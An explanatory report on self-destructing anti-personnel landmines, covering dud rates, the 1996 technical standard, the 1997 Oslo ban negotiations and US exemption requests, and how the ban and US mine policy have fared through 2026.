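### How deminers and soldiers dealt with the uncertainty

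A deminer who finds a Gator mine can't see whether it broke on landing, never armed, or armed and then failed. In one American test, an anti-tank mine didn't explode when triggered but activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. The safe course is to treat every dud as live. Under American procedures, disposal teams wait 22 days, the longest self-destruct setting plus a 50 percent safety margin, and then normally blow up the dud where it lies, from a distance.

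For clearance, then, it makes little difference whether 4% or 100% of duds are dangerous. Teams still have to search the land and destroy each dud with the same care. Self-destruction saved much of this work, since about 99% of the mines seem to have destroyed themselves. CMS destroyed about 350,000 mines of all kinds in its sector, including stockpiled ones, so the American duds were well under 1% of the total.

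Soldiers often didn't know where the mines were or when they would expire. An Army report found that the Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and that units in the ground offensive had manoeuvred through minefields they didn't know about. The self-destruct times were "next to impossible to obtain" and pass to commanders on the ground, according to a Pentagon fact sheet, so troops often couldn't tell how long to wait for the mines to expire.

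Timothy Connolly, a Gulf War veteran who later became a senior Pentagon official, told Human Rights Watch that many officers had privately said they would never use scatterable mines in their own area of operations, because they were unwilling to risk their soldiers' lives on the timers working as designed. His account is second-hand and he was a critic of the mines, but GAO also found in Pentagon reports that some commanders were reluctant to use mines where friendly forces might have to pass.

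### The claim that 40% of one mine were hazardous duds

The worst reliability figure for any American self-destructing mine is for the Modular Pack Mine System (MOPMS), a box that soldiers place by hand and trigger by radio. It throws out 21 mines, four of them anti-personnel. Citing court documents, Human Rights Watch reported that 40% of the anti-personnel mines were potentially lethal duds. It also reported that the Army had received only 50,000 of a planned 183,000 mines, for $209 million, or $4,180 each. Scientists had been unable to develop a fully accurate way to test the self-destruct device in every mine.

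The programme certainly had problems. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Mine Types* describes technical malfunctions and rising costs, and records that the government cancelled a second production contract in 1993. The 40% figure is much less certain. Its immediate source is a 1996 article in the trade newspaper *Defense Week* by Andrew Cooper, who also researched and wrote Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997), so the article is not independent confirmation. In that report, Cooper named the lawsuit he had drawn on and said its papers included testimony about "alleged faults" in one of the Army's mine systems.

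The lawsuit was against Accudyne, a defence contractor in Wisconsin, and its parent company, Alliant Techsystems. Five individuals and a legal foundation brought it under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of any money recovered. They alleged that the companies had knowingly made false claims for payment (Shabaz, 1995, *U.S. ex rel. Fallon v. Accudyne Corp*). According to Judge Easterbrook in the appeals court, the allegation about MOPMS was that Accudyne had failed to test some control and sensor electronics properly and had supplied false data about whether they met the specifications.

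That accusation concerns factory tests and does not establish how many finished mines were duds. New York Law Journal's *Guarding Against False Claims Act Suits* (1995) covered the 1995 ruling because the ruling might expose government contractors to lawsuits over breaches of environmental law, not because of mine reliability. Without a court finding or published test results to support it, the 40% figure is best treated as an unproven claim from a disputed case. It is also more than 200 times the rate of hazardous duds in the Volcano test.

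The accusation about testing is also worrying, because proving-ground results apply only to mines that leave the factory in the same condition as those tested. If a manufacturer skips its checks or falsifies the data, an army may not learn that a batch is defective until it uses the mines. The 1996 rules give other governments no right to inspect the mines.

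## Why negotiators in 1997 refused to exempt self-deactivating mines

Governments had to choose between a technical standard and a ban before most of the evidence on reliability was public. They adopted the standard in May 1996, when every state had to agree. About 90 states then met in Oslo in September 1997, where a two-thirds majority was enough, and adopted the ban.

### Bargaining over percentages, 1995–96

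CCW members met in Vienna on 25 September 1995 to revise their rules on mines. They broadly agreed that self-destructing mines were better for civilians than persistent ones. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference of States Parties to Conventional Weapons Convention* (1995), a press summary, the talks broke down over technical requirements, although questions of sovereignty, such as whether the rules should cover civil wars, had at first seemed harder. Several governments wanted loopholes for mines they made or held in large numbers.

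The conference president, Johan Molander of Sweden, offered a compromise text on 11 October, two days before the session was due to end. The table compares it with Russia's counter-proposal and with the rules that governments adopted the following May.

| Rule for scattered anti-personnel mines | Molander's text | Russian proposal | Adopted in May 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that must self-destruct within 30 days | 95% | 90% | 90% |
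| Back-up | 99.9% effective by day 200 | "effective", with no deadline | no more than 1 mine in 1,000 still working after day 120 |
| Longest delay before complying | 8 years (for detectability) | 15 years (for self-destruct) | 9 years |

China wanted even more time than Russia. When the talks resumed in Geneva in January 1996, it asked for 25 years to comply and for mines that could stay live for up to five years, according to RFE/RL's *U.N. Land Mine Conference Debates Controls*. Its delegate had argued in Vienna that all states had a legitimate right to use mines against foreign aggression (United Nations, 1995). India would promise only to make its mines detectable "as soon as feasible", but it also wanted to ban all scatterable mines, including the self-destructing ones the United States relied on.

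The United States and Britain pressed for strict standards. In October 1995, a British minister told the House of Lords that his government had worked extremely hard for them and that "a total ban at this stage is unrealistic" (Hansard 1995). Diplomats called the January session a meeting on "technical issues", but the ICRC told them that the technical provisions were the core of the rules on mines (ICRC 1996).

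Croatia complained on the last day that governments had lowered the required self-destruct rate to 90%. The lower rate made less difference than it seems, because the deadline for the back-up also became earlier. For every 1,000 mines, Molander's text would have let 50 stay live for up to 170 more days, or about 23 mine-years. The adopted rule lets 100 stay live for up to 90 more days, or about 25 mine-years. The more serious loosening was in how many mines may stay live after the back-up deadline. If the press summary is exact, Molander's back-up had to disable 99.9% of the mines whose timers failed, which would have left one live mine in 20,000.

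The nine-year phase-in for the technical requirements was a larger concession. In the closing debate on 3 May 1996, Australia's delegate said that a few states had made it a precondition for agreement. Switzerland's delegate pointed out that the protocol itself would not take effect for two or three years, so some states could wait 11 or 12 years before meeting the requirements. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996).

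By then support for a ban was growing quickly. Only 14 countries had favoured one when the conference opened, and the UN Secretary-General now counted 34, according to the United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996). Britain had joined them in April, though it kept the right to use its remaining mines in exceptional circumstances. But Molander thought that most states probably still opposed a ban, so the consensus rule was not the only obstacle to a ban within the CCW. Canada's delegate confirmed at the closing session that his government would invite to Ottawa the countries that wanted a ban.

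### Austria's drafts and the word "primarily"

In October 1996, fifty governments met in Ottawa to discuss strategy, with another 24 observing. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, ended the meeting by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby recall that the invitation surprised the governments present, and that many people considered the 1996 protocol the strictest agreement then possible. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban treaty.

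Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. It banned the use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, but it copied the 1996 definition, including the word "primarily". When 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, they were about evenly split over that wording. The ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) wanted "primarily" removed because they considered it a loophole. According to Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch, a leading campaigner, gave the example of Britain, which had reclassified one of its anti-personnel mines as "a runway denial mine" before it endorsed the Ottawa process.

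Austria dropped the word "primarily" in its second draft, in March 1997, and added a sentence exempting anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. The sentence echoed a statement that Germany had read out in May 1996, on behalf of about 20 governments including the United States, to explain what "primarily" meant.

The Pentagon objected that without "primarily" someone could stretch the definition. It had expected the new wording to cover four or five types of American mine, but its own study found that 35 weapon systems were at risk. It did not publish the list, which reportedly included some artillery shells and cluster bombs. This objection is hard to reconcile with the American position of 1996, when the US delegate agreed entirely with Germany's explanation that "primarily" only protected anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices. The new sentence already exempted those mines,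 so "primarily" was unnecessary unless it protected other weapons too. If it protected some 30 other systems, the campaigners had good reason to distrust it.

The final treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This definition depends on what sets the mine off, not on how long it stays live, so allowing self-destructing mines would have required an explicit exception.

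### How the Oslo rules worked

The United States stayed out of these talks for the first half of 1997. It preferred the Conference on Disarmament, a standing UN forum in Geneva that works by consensus and includes Russia, China and other big producers of mines. By the summer, the Conference had not agreed on an agenda for the year. In June, 97 states signed a declaration in Brussels that endorsed a comprehensive ban and sent Austria's third draft to Oslo for the final negotiation. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Decision to Join Ottawa Process on Landmines* (1997) records that on 18 August the White House announced it would take part, to secure a treaty that protected American security interests.

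Norway, the host, had already set rules under which a two-thirds majority would decide where delegates could not reach consensus. Only states that had formally supported the Brussels Declaration could vote, and all others were observers. The United States therefore had to endorse a comprehensive ban before it could negotiate exceptions.

A single government could block a ban in the CCW, but the draft in Oslo already contained the ban, and adding an exception required the support of two-thirds of the participants. African states made up about a third of the participants, and some, such as Angola and Mozambique, were among the most heavily mined countries in the world. Velin (1997) reported from the conference in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that the African states were united enough to stop any concession to the United States. Jacob Selebi of South Africa, who chaired the talks, never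 called a vote. He and his coordinators judged where the majority stood on each point and moved on.

### The exceptions that governments sought

The United States tabled its main proposals on the opening day, 1 September. One would have exempted "activities in support of a United Nations Command" where such a command had concluded an armistice. It did not name Korea, but Korea was the only place that fitted the description. In *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, President Clinton (1997) explained that some 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a million North Korean soldiers, 27 miles from Seoul, and that the mines lay in marked areas of a border zone where no civilians lived. American negotiators offered to limit the number of mines to what the purpose required. Delegates discussed the proposal at length and refused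 it.

This exception had little to do with safety features, since the mines Clinton wanted to keep along the border were persistent. The United States made a separate proposal for self-destructing anti-personnel mines packed in the same canister as anti-tank mines, as in Gator and Volcano. It wanted the treaty to treat them as anti-handling devices. The draft defined an anti-handling device as something "part of, linked to, attached to or placed under" the mine it protects. Scattered mines land separately, so the United States asked to add "or near", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

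Delegates asked how near an anti-tank mine a small mine had to be to count as an anti-handling device. One negotiator told Velin that relabeling the small mines this way was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". The Americans also struggled to use the new terms consistently. The White House's *Landmines and Anti-Tank Munitions* (1997) calls the small mines "submunitions, i.e., anti-handling devices", but cites tests of 32,000 "APL", or anti-personnel landmines, as evidence that they are reliable.

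The sharpest criticism of this proposal came from supporters of the mines. In *Amended Mines Protocol* (1998), a report on whether the United States should ratify the 1996 rules, the majority of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations held that self-destructing mines were harmless after a war and that banning them was a mistake. But it called the argument about mixed packages "diplomatically untenable" and noted that even Australia and South Korea opposed it. According to the committee, American negotiators made progress only when they explained to other delegations that the mines would destroy themselves. Near the end of the conference, they gave up this advantage by dropping the condition that mines in mixed packages had to self-destruct. The committee pointed out that an army could then have filled a canister with hundreds of persistent, undetectable anti-personnel mines and made it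 legal by adding one anti-tank mine.

The third American request was for more time. The United States first wanted the treaty to take effect only after 60 countries had ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and three-quarters of the countries that had historically produced and used mines. Russia or China could then have delayed the ban indefinitely by not ratifying. Delegates settled on ratification by any 40 countries. The Americans then asked that any state be allowed to put off the bans on using and stockpiling mines for up to nine years, and were willing to accept conditions similar to those in the 1996 protocol during that time. This was the closest any American proposal came to a general exemption for self-destructing mines, although it was temporary.

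Accounts differ on how the deferral failed. The Senate committee wrote that the conference rejected it. According to Maslen and Herby, delegates considered a transition period open to every state, but dropped the idea because the United States did not think the provision went far enough to let it join early. Both accounts could be true if other governments were willing to discuss only a weaker version. Late in the talks, Canada's prime minister telephoned Clinton to suggest that the United States drop all its demands except a long deferral. The ICBL and the firmest supporters of a ban denounced the idea.

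The United States also wanted a country under attack to be able to leave the treaty. Delegates agreed instead that withdrawal would take six months, and that a country at war when the six months ended would stay bound until the war was over.

Australia made one of two other proposals that went further than a delay, asking to exempt mines whose effects could be limited exclusively to combatants. Delegates refused, partly because they believed that nobody had made or was developing such a mine. It would have protected civilians while it was active, which a timer does not do. But since no such mine existed, the refusal does not show how delegates would have treated one.

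Another state, which Maslen and Herby do not name, wanted the treaty to let governments use mines "under exceptional circumstances" for their national security. Britain and Portugal had put similar exceptions in their national policies in 1996. Delegates thought such a clause would undermine the rest of the treaty, since a government was most likely to want mines in exactly those circumstances.

The American delegation asked on 16 September for a 24-hour delay to find support for its exemptions. The next day its leader, Eric Newsom, announced that it had found none, as RFE/RL (1997) reported, and the delegation withdrew its proposals. According to Velin, however, Australia, Germany and Spain had been willing to support some of the American demands, though far fewer than two-thirds of the participants were. The conference formally adopted the treaty on 18 September. Axworthy said that the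 states in favour of a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

### Why some anti-vehicle mines stayed legal

The treaty did exempt anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, even though they can kill a person on foot. This was mainly because many of the governments in the Ottawa process would have left if it had tried to ban anti-tank mines. Goose called the exempted mines "the functional equivalent" of anti-personnel mines. The ICRC had warned in 1996 that scattered anti-tank mines with anti-handling devices would be just as dangerous to civilians as anti-personnel mines, but would usually kill their victims rather than injure them.

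American negotiators used this exemption to argue for one of their own. They told the working group on definitions, which met on 3 September with about 28 governments present, that their mixed packages were less dangerous to civilians than the anti-vehicle mines the draft allowed. They had a point about duration, because the draft would have banned a Gator anti-personnel mine set for four hours but could have allowed an anti-tank mine with an anti-handling device that stayed live for decades.

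Canada and Norway replied that the draft did not allow an anti-vehicle mine that an innocent person could set off. The group then worked this into the definition of an anti-handling device, according to a day-by-day history by Goose, deputy head of the ICBL delegation, published by The Monitor. Britain proposed including devices that react when someone tries to tamper with the mine "or otherwise disturb" it. Norway added "intentionally", so that a device that fires when a farmer brushes against it would fall outside the definition, and a mine fitted with one would count as an anti-personnel mine. Britain accepted the change on 5 September. Australia later asked the full conference to recognise this understanding, and nobody objected.

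Goose was a campaigner with a stake in this reading, but Maslen and Herby, who were in Oslo for the ICRC, also report that a number of states supported it. The weakness is that so much depends on one adverb. The text does not define how light a touch counts as innocent, and nobody drew up a list of acceptable devices. About two years later, Human Rights Watch listed anti-vehicle mines from at least 13 member or signatory countries as likely to explode from an unintentional act.

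The Senate committee explained the exemption more cynically, saying that Austria had written it to keep selling its own anti-handling device. Austria did make such mines, and several are on the Human Rights Watch list. But the committee offered no evidence about Austria's motives, and the wording came from a statement that the United States had itself supported.

### The case for an exemption

American officials argued that the crisis came from persistent mines, which had filled the fields of Angola and Cambodia, and not from self-destructing ones. Clinton said that, as far as he knew, American self-destructing mines had never killed or maimed a civilian. The Senate committee said there would be "little or no humanitarian APL problem today" if every army had followed the 1996 rules for the previous thirty years.

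They were right about the cause, but a good record was easier to keep while few armies had self-deactivating mines. In July 1997 a Pentagon official said that "few other nations have" them. Their main combat test had been one short war, fought largely in desert. The ICRC feared that the 1996 rules would encourage armies to make, trade and use a new generation of mines, and nobody could know how less careful forces would use them. The committee's claim also assumed that armies would follow the rules, but Pakistan's delegate had observed in 1996 that the worst abuse of mines came after the original 1980 rules took effect, because many users ignored or broke those rules.

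The military argued that the mines protected soldiers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate committee that, according to modelling, an enemy took nearly ten times as long to get through anti-tank mines when anti-personnel mines were mixed in. The Pentagon estimated that losing the mines without a replacement would raise American casualties by 15% in the first phase of a war in the Persian Gulf. The committee did not explain how the Pentagon reached that figure.

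Military opinion was divided. General Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said in 1993 that "we kill more Americans with our mines than we do anybody else." In April 1996, fifteen retired senior officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the Gulf War, wrote that anti-personnel mines were not essential. But these officers were a minority, and even the ICBL's coordinator, Jody Williams, said that nobody in their right mind denied the usefulness of mines. The Senate committee's minority gave a better reply, that a weapon's usefulness does not settle whether to allow it, since states have banned poison gas and other weapons that might sometimes save their soldiers' lives.

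American and Russian officials argued that a ban would achieve little without the main producers. Clinton said the problem would never be solved "until we get the producers" to stop. Sergey Lavrov, Russia's ambassador to the UN, had called a ban written without those countries "senseless". The main producers were more likely to accept a technical standard, since China, Russia and Pakistan had all accepted the 1996 standard.

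This was a weak argument for an exemption in Oslo. Delegates told Velin that Russia and China would not sign any clear ban in the foreseeable future, and that weakening the text to suit the United States would not change either country's mind. A ban would not release them from the 1996 standard either. The ICRC added that important humanitarian rules had rarely had every country's support at the start. Two major powers had voted against banning expanding bullets in 1899, and some states took decades to ratify the 1925 ban on poison gas, yet most countries came to respect both rules.

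### The case against an exemption

The most basic objection was that a self-destructing mine is as indiscriminate as any other while it is live. The ICRC said in May 1996 that the new models would have "virtually the same effects, at least in the short term". The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996) records the ICRC's regret that, for the first time, a humanitarian treaty had promoted new versions of an indiscriminate weapon instead of banning it. The Secretary-General said at the same session that "no mechanism, no contraption" could legitimise such a weapon.

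The United States replied that its forces laid these mines only when battle was imminent, in places where tanks were about to attack. That lowers the risk to civilians, but wars also drive people onto the roads. Lieutenant General James Hollingsworth, a retired commander of American forces in Korea, expected large numbers of refugees in the area where the army planned to scatter thousands of self-destructing mines, and he called the plan "a game plan for disaster".

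Delegates also argued over whether the treaty should say that mines are indiscriminate. Austria's first draft described them that way, but governments had the phrase removed because it implied that armies already using mines were breaking the law. In Oslo the United States and Britain also tried to keep the idea out of the preamble, but they failed, and the preamble bases the ban partly on the principle that armies must distinguish between civilians and combatants. For anyone who accepts that reasoning, data on how reliably mines self-destruct matters little.

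India objected to scattering mines from the air or by artillery. Its delegate said in 1996 that nobody could accurately map mines laid this way, with or without a timer, so fences and warning signs could not protect civilians from them. Scattering also makes it easy to lay far more mines. According to the Senate committee, two soldiers with the Volcano system can lay a minefield in under ten minutes, while 30 engineers would need five hours to lay a similar one by hand, which is at least 450 times as much labour. The number of mines would rise by less than that because armies still have to buy them. After a war, self-destruction would probably reduce the danger by more than the extra mines increased it, but India was also worried about civilians during the war.

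Carl von Essen of Save the Children, the ICBL's spokesman at Vienna, said that "tinkering" with self-destruction and failure rates would not help because the crisis had no technical solution. American officials replied that only one of the 32,000 mines they had tested had missed its set time, by an hour. That figure leaves out duds that never armed, which deminers still have to clear.

Fairness between rich and poor armies was another concern. Mexico's delegate complained in 1996 that the new requirements eliminated cheap mines and encouraged expensive ones. The ICRC (1996) warned that poorly equipped forces might be unable or unwilling to pay more for mines that self-destruct, and such forces had laid many of the mines that were killing civilians. An exemption in a ban treaty would have made the inequality worse, because poor countries would have had to give up the only mines they could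 afford while the United States kept its own.

The Senate committee thought that even low-technology countries could make self-deactivating mines, since a low-quality battery would only deactivate the mine sooner. This does not address the objection about self-destruct mechanisms, which are harder to make reliable. Poorer countries could have bought finished mines, but not from the United States, which had stopped exporting them. South Korea, which was not a poor country, wanted to replace about a million persistent mines with American ones that destroyed themselves after four hours, but the export moratorium prevented it.

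It is less clear how much this inequality mattered in Oslo. The African states that held out against exceptions may have resented a rule that suited the American arsenal, but Velin's account suggests a more direct reason: many were living with the mines and wanted an early ban with no exceptions.

The last objection was that one exception would invite others. Williams said in Brussels that the ICBL wanted a treaty "without exceptions, reservations or loopholes" and would not accept concessions for any government. The American proposals in Oslo illustrated the danger, because within three weeks a request to protect one kind of self-destructing mine had turned into wording that would have allowed persistent ones.

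Clinton replied that the treaty already had an exception, worded so that it covered other countries' anti-tank systems but not American ones. His complaint about inconsistency was fair, and the uncertainty over anti-handling devices shows that the exception did make the ban less clear. But many governments had made that exception a condition of joining, and the United States could not find enough support for a second one.

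## How the ban and the standard have fared since 1997

Most of the world's armies gave up their anti-personnel mines, even though China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of the 1997 ban. The United States also hardly used its own mines for decades. Critics had predicted at the time of the ban that it would achieve little without the main producers. Most of the big producers accepted the 1996 technical standard, but it allowed them to keep making persistent mines.

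### Members, stockpiles and clearance

The ban took effect on 1 March 1999. By June 2025 it had 166 members, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), and no country had ever left. Five European countries have since left and Lebanon has joined, bringing membership to 162, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026).

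Countries outside the treaty can support it in the UN General Assembly, which votes every year on a resolution urging all states to join. The resolution passed by 142 votes to none in 1997, with 18 abstentions, and by 173 to one in 2024, with Russia against and 14 abstentions. Voting for it does not commit a government to anything. Myanmar has voted in favour since 2022, although its army has laid mines every year since the campaign began its annual reports in 1999.

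The most solid result of the ban is the destruction of stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Many of those mines might never have left their warehouses, so the number doesn't measure lives saved, but no later government can lay or sell them. The 1996 standard required nothing similar. Greece and Ukraine missed their 2008 and 2010 deadlines under the ban and still hold stocks.

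Clearance has gone much more slowly. The treaty allows ten years, but 26 of the 32 members that still have mined land to clear have been working on it for at least 20. Members agreed in 2014 to aim to finish by 2025, but only five have finished since then. In 2024 members returned about 1,115 square kilometres to use and destroyed at least 105,640 anti-personnel mines. They released 80% of that land using interviews, records and other information, without searching the ground. As in the abandoned village in Mozambique, fear of mines had kept people off far more land than was actually mined. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

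### Production, trade and use

More than 50 countries have made anti-personnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including Egypt, Israel and Nepal, which never joined the ban. Landmine Monitor lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have not ruled out future production.

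Governments now rarely trade anti-personnel mines openly. The only cases in the latest findings are Iran, which advertised mines for export, and the United States, which sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The ban is not the only reason for the decline. The United States had exported more than 5.6 million anti-personnel mines to 38 countries from 1969 until it stopped in 1992, five years before the treaty.

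The ban has been less successful at stopping the use of mines. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, Landmine Monitor found new use by Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, and growing signs of use by Ukraine, a member of the treaty. Armed groups used mines in 13 countries. Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of planting mines that maimed Thai soldiers on the countries' disputed border in July and August 2025. Cambodia replied that the mines were old, but a British expert who studied photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most.

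### Casualties in 2025

Human Rights Watch reports that Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. At least 1,955 of them died and 4,930 survived with injuries, according to the Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026).

Besides anti-personnel mines, the total covers anti-vehicle mines, improvised mines, remnants of cluster munitions, and other bombs, shells and grenades that failed to explode or that armies abandoned. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties, about a third, and factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540, about a quarter. The figure for factory-made mines had tripled since 2020 and was the highest since 2011.

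Even a perfect self-destruct mechanism in every factory-made anti-personnel mine would therefore have prevented only a minority of these casualties. The ban covers improvised mines set off by their victims, but armed groups make many of them, and only states can join the treaty.

About half the casualties in 2025 were in two countries outside the ban, Myanmar with 1,891 and Syria with 1,602, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Syria the number rose by more than half as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Self-destruction is meant to solve this problem of explosives that outlast a war, but a timer in a mine does nothing about unexploded shells.

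In Myanmar the war continues and both sides are laying mines. The army puts them around its bases, phone towers and pipelines, and villagers step on them while farming or gathering firewood. Timers that disable mines after a set period would protect people who walk past a base long after the soldiers have left, but not people who walk past a newly mined base.

It is hard to say how many casualties the ban has prevented. The 1990s estimate of 26,000 victims a year was not a count of recorded cases, so comparing it with the current figure of 6,929 would probably exaggerate the fall. That figure is a minimum, because many casualties go unreported.

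### Who followed the technical standard

China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are outside the ban but belong to Amended Protocol II. Some other countries outside the ban have not accepted the standard either. Cuba and Uzbekistan accept only the weaker rules of 1980, Egypt and Vietnam belong to none of the CCW's protocols, and Iran, North Korea and Syria belong to no treaty on mines.

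A country can join the protocol and keep persistent mines, because soldiers may still lay them by hand in fenced and guarded areas. India can therefore make such mines and still comply with the standard. Its state-owned manufacturer has made copies of two old American mines, the M-14 and the M-16. The M-16 has no self-destruct mechanism, and the United States bought its last ones in 1990. At the end of 2021 the Indian army received the first of 700,000 new blast mines, called Nipun, to replace the M-14.

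Russia makes some mines with the required features. Its forces in Ukraine have used the POM-3, a rocket-delivered mine that self-destructs and senses footsteps through the ground. The mine's designers claimed in a 2015 television interview that it could distinguish combatants from civilians by their footsteps. If that is true, the POM-3 is the kind of mine that delegates in Oslo thought nobody was developing when they refused Australia's exemption. The claim is hard to believe, because a farmer carrying a load may walk much like a soldier carrying a pack.

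Countries have objected to Russia's use of mines even though one of the mines has safety features. In November 2024, Ukraine and 45 other delegations told the CCW's members that they were alarmed by reports of Russian drones dropping PFM-1 anti-personnel mines in densely populated areas. The protocol requires armies to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but gives other members no way to inspect or punish a country whose army fails to take them.

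Enforcement of the ban is not much stronger. Thailand used a procedure in the treaty to demand an explanation from Cambodia, but the dispute continued. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian rockets had scattered mines around Izium in 2022, when Russia held the city, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Ukraine told other members in June 2024 that it had opened an investigation, but has given no update at later treaty meetings.

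The war in Ukraine also supports the ICRC's warning that poorly equipped forces would not pay for self-destruct mechanisms. In a December 2024 social media post, a Ukrainian group was raising money for 10,000 3D-printed mines for drones to drop, and said the mines had no self-destruct mechanism. Another post quoted a price of 100 hryvnia, about $2.50, for a simple blast mine, though it is unclear whether that included the explosive. The United States had estimated that self-destruct and self-deactivation would add up to $20 per mine, eight times that price. Ukraine's government says that the country doesn't produce anti-personnel mines. If the posts are accurate, the printed mines violate both the ban and the 1996 standard, which requires mines dropped from aircraft, including drones, to self-destruct.

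### American policy since 2004

President Clinton aimed for the United States to join the ban in 2006. The Bush administration rejected the treaty in 2004, as Just Security recounts, and US policy has reversed again with every change of party in the White House since.

| Policy | Use of self-destructing anti-personnel mines | New production | Joining the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2004 | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
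| Obama, 2014 | Only in Korea | Forbidden | Eventual goal |
| Trump, 2020 | Allowed anywhere | Allowed | Rejected |
| Biden, 2022 | Only in Korea | Forbidden | Eventual goal |
| Trump, December 2025 (interim) | Allowed anywhere | Allowed | Not a goal |

American practice changed much less than American policy. American forces are confirmed to have used only one anti-personnel mine after the Gulf War of 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States Mine Ban Policy*. The United States last produced anti-personnel mines in 1997. The first Trump administration allowed the armed forces to acquire more, but they never did. The stockpile fell from about 10.4 million in 2002 to about 3 million by 2014.

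The ban probably contributed to this restraint. Obama and Biden both adopted most of its rules as policy, and the United States spent more than $2 billion on weapons that could replace anti-personnel mines. But the United States also had less military need for scatterable mines, which are most useful against an advancing armoured force, because its troops seldom faced one after 1991.

The stockpile was also ageing, and its batteries were expected to deteriorate until all the mines were unusable by the early 2030s. About nine in ten of the mines in 2010 were ADAM artillery mines. Under Obama's policy, the military would not replace the mines.

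On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and twelve days later it announced a second shipment. Its own 2022 policy had ruled out both exporting such mines and helping anyone outside Korea to do what the ban forbids. Officials called the transfer a "limited exception", according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). They did not disclose the types of mine, but images from the front appear to show ADAM mines.

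The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, warned that the failure rates of these mines were unpredictable because they were nearly 30 years old. The concern is fair, but the mines need their batteries to fire, so ageing should mainly produce more duds. In June 2025 Russian soldiers posted photographs of what they said were ADAM mines they had found while clearing the Kursk region. ADAM's longest setting is 48 hours, so any intact mine had either landed within the previous two days or failed to self-destruct. The photographs can't show whether a failed mine was still live.

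On 2 December 2025 the Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, cancelled Biden's policy. Its memo justified the change in almost the same words the department had used in 2020, citing "critical warfighting capabilities". The interim policy that replaced Biden's has no geographic limits. Regional commanders may approve the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances, and need only notify the secretary afterwards. The armed forces may destroy stockpiled mines only if the mines are unsafe or no longer work.

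But the memo still requires every mine to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up self-deactivation feature. These requirements go further than the 1996 standard because they also cover hand-laid and anti-vehicle mines. The memo also requires regular checks on the reliability of stored mines, but it sets no new limit on how many may fail.

The Daily Herald noted in its report on the memo that ordnance experts have long warned of high failure rates in mines of this kind. The duds in Kuwait support their warning, though few of them may have been live.

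The memo required a review and a recommendation for a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final policy. A month after the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking it what the current policy was. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, describes the December memo as the policy in force. Under its terms, the interim guidance applies until the secretary signs a replacement.

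### Anti-vehicle mines near Shiraz

On 26 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Iranian media published photographs of metal canisters on the ground south of Shiraz. The news agency Tasnim called them "explosive packages" somewhat larger than tuna cans. It said that aircraft had dropped them, that they exploded when people opened them, and that several people had died. State television also reported several deaths.

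Three independent weapons experts told Bellingcat, an open-source research group, that the objects appeared to be BLU-91/B mines, according to CBS News (2026). The BLU-91/B is the anti-vehicle mine in the American Gator system. Bellingcat traced some of the images to the village of Kafari, about two kilometres from the reported entrance to an underground missile base. It said the United States was the only country in the war known to possess these mines. US Central Command declined to say whether it had used them.

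The location suggests a military purpose. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) argued in *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?* that mines could keep launchers from leaving the base and repair vehicles from reaching it. They could not rule out that Iran had planted copies for propaganda, though they thought it unlikely that Iran had access to real mines. American use is therefore the most likely explanation, but neither this nor the deaths have been confirmed.

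If American forces did drop the mines, it was their first significant use of scatterable mines since 1991. It would not have violated the ban even if the United States were a member, because the BLU-91/B is an anti-vehicle mine. Gator dispensers usually hold anti-personnel mines as well, and in a letter to the Pentagon, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether any had been dropped. But the photographs showed only anti-vehicle mines, and the United States has at least tested dispensers that hold nothing else, so American restraint on anti-personnel mines may have continued.

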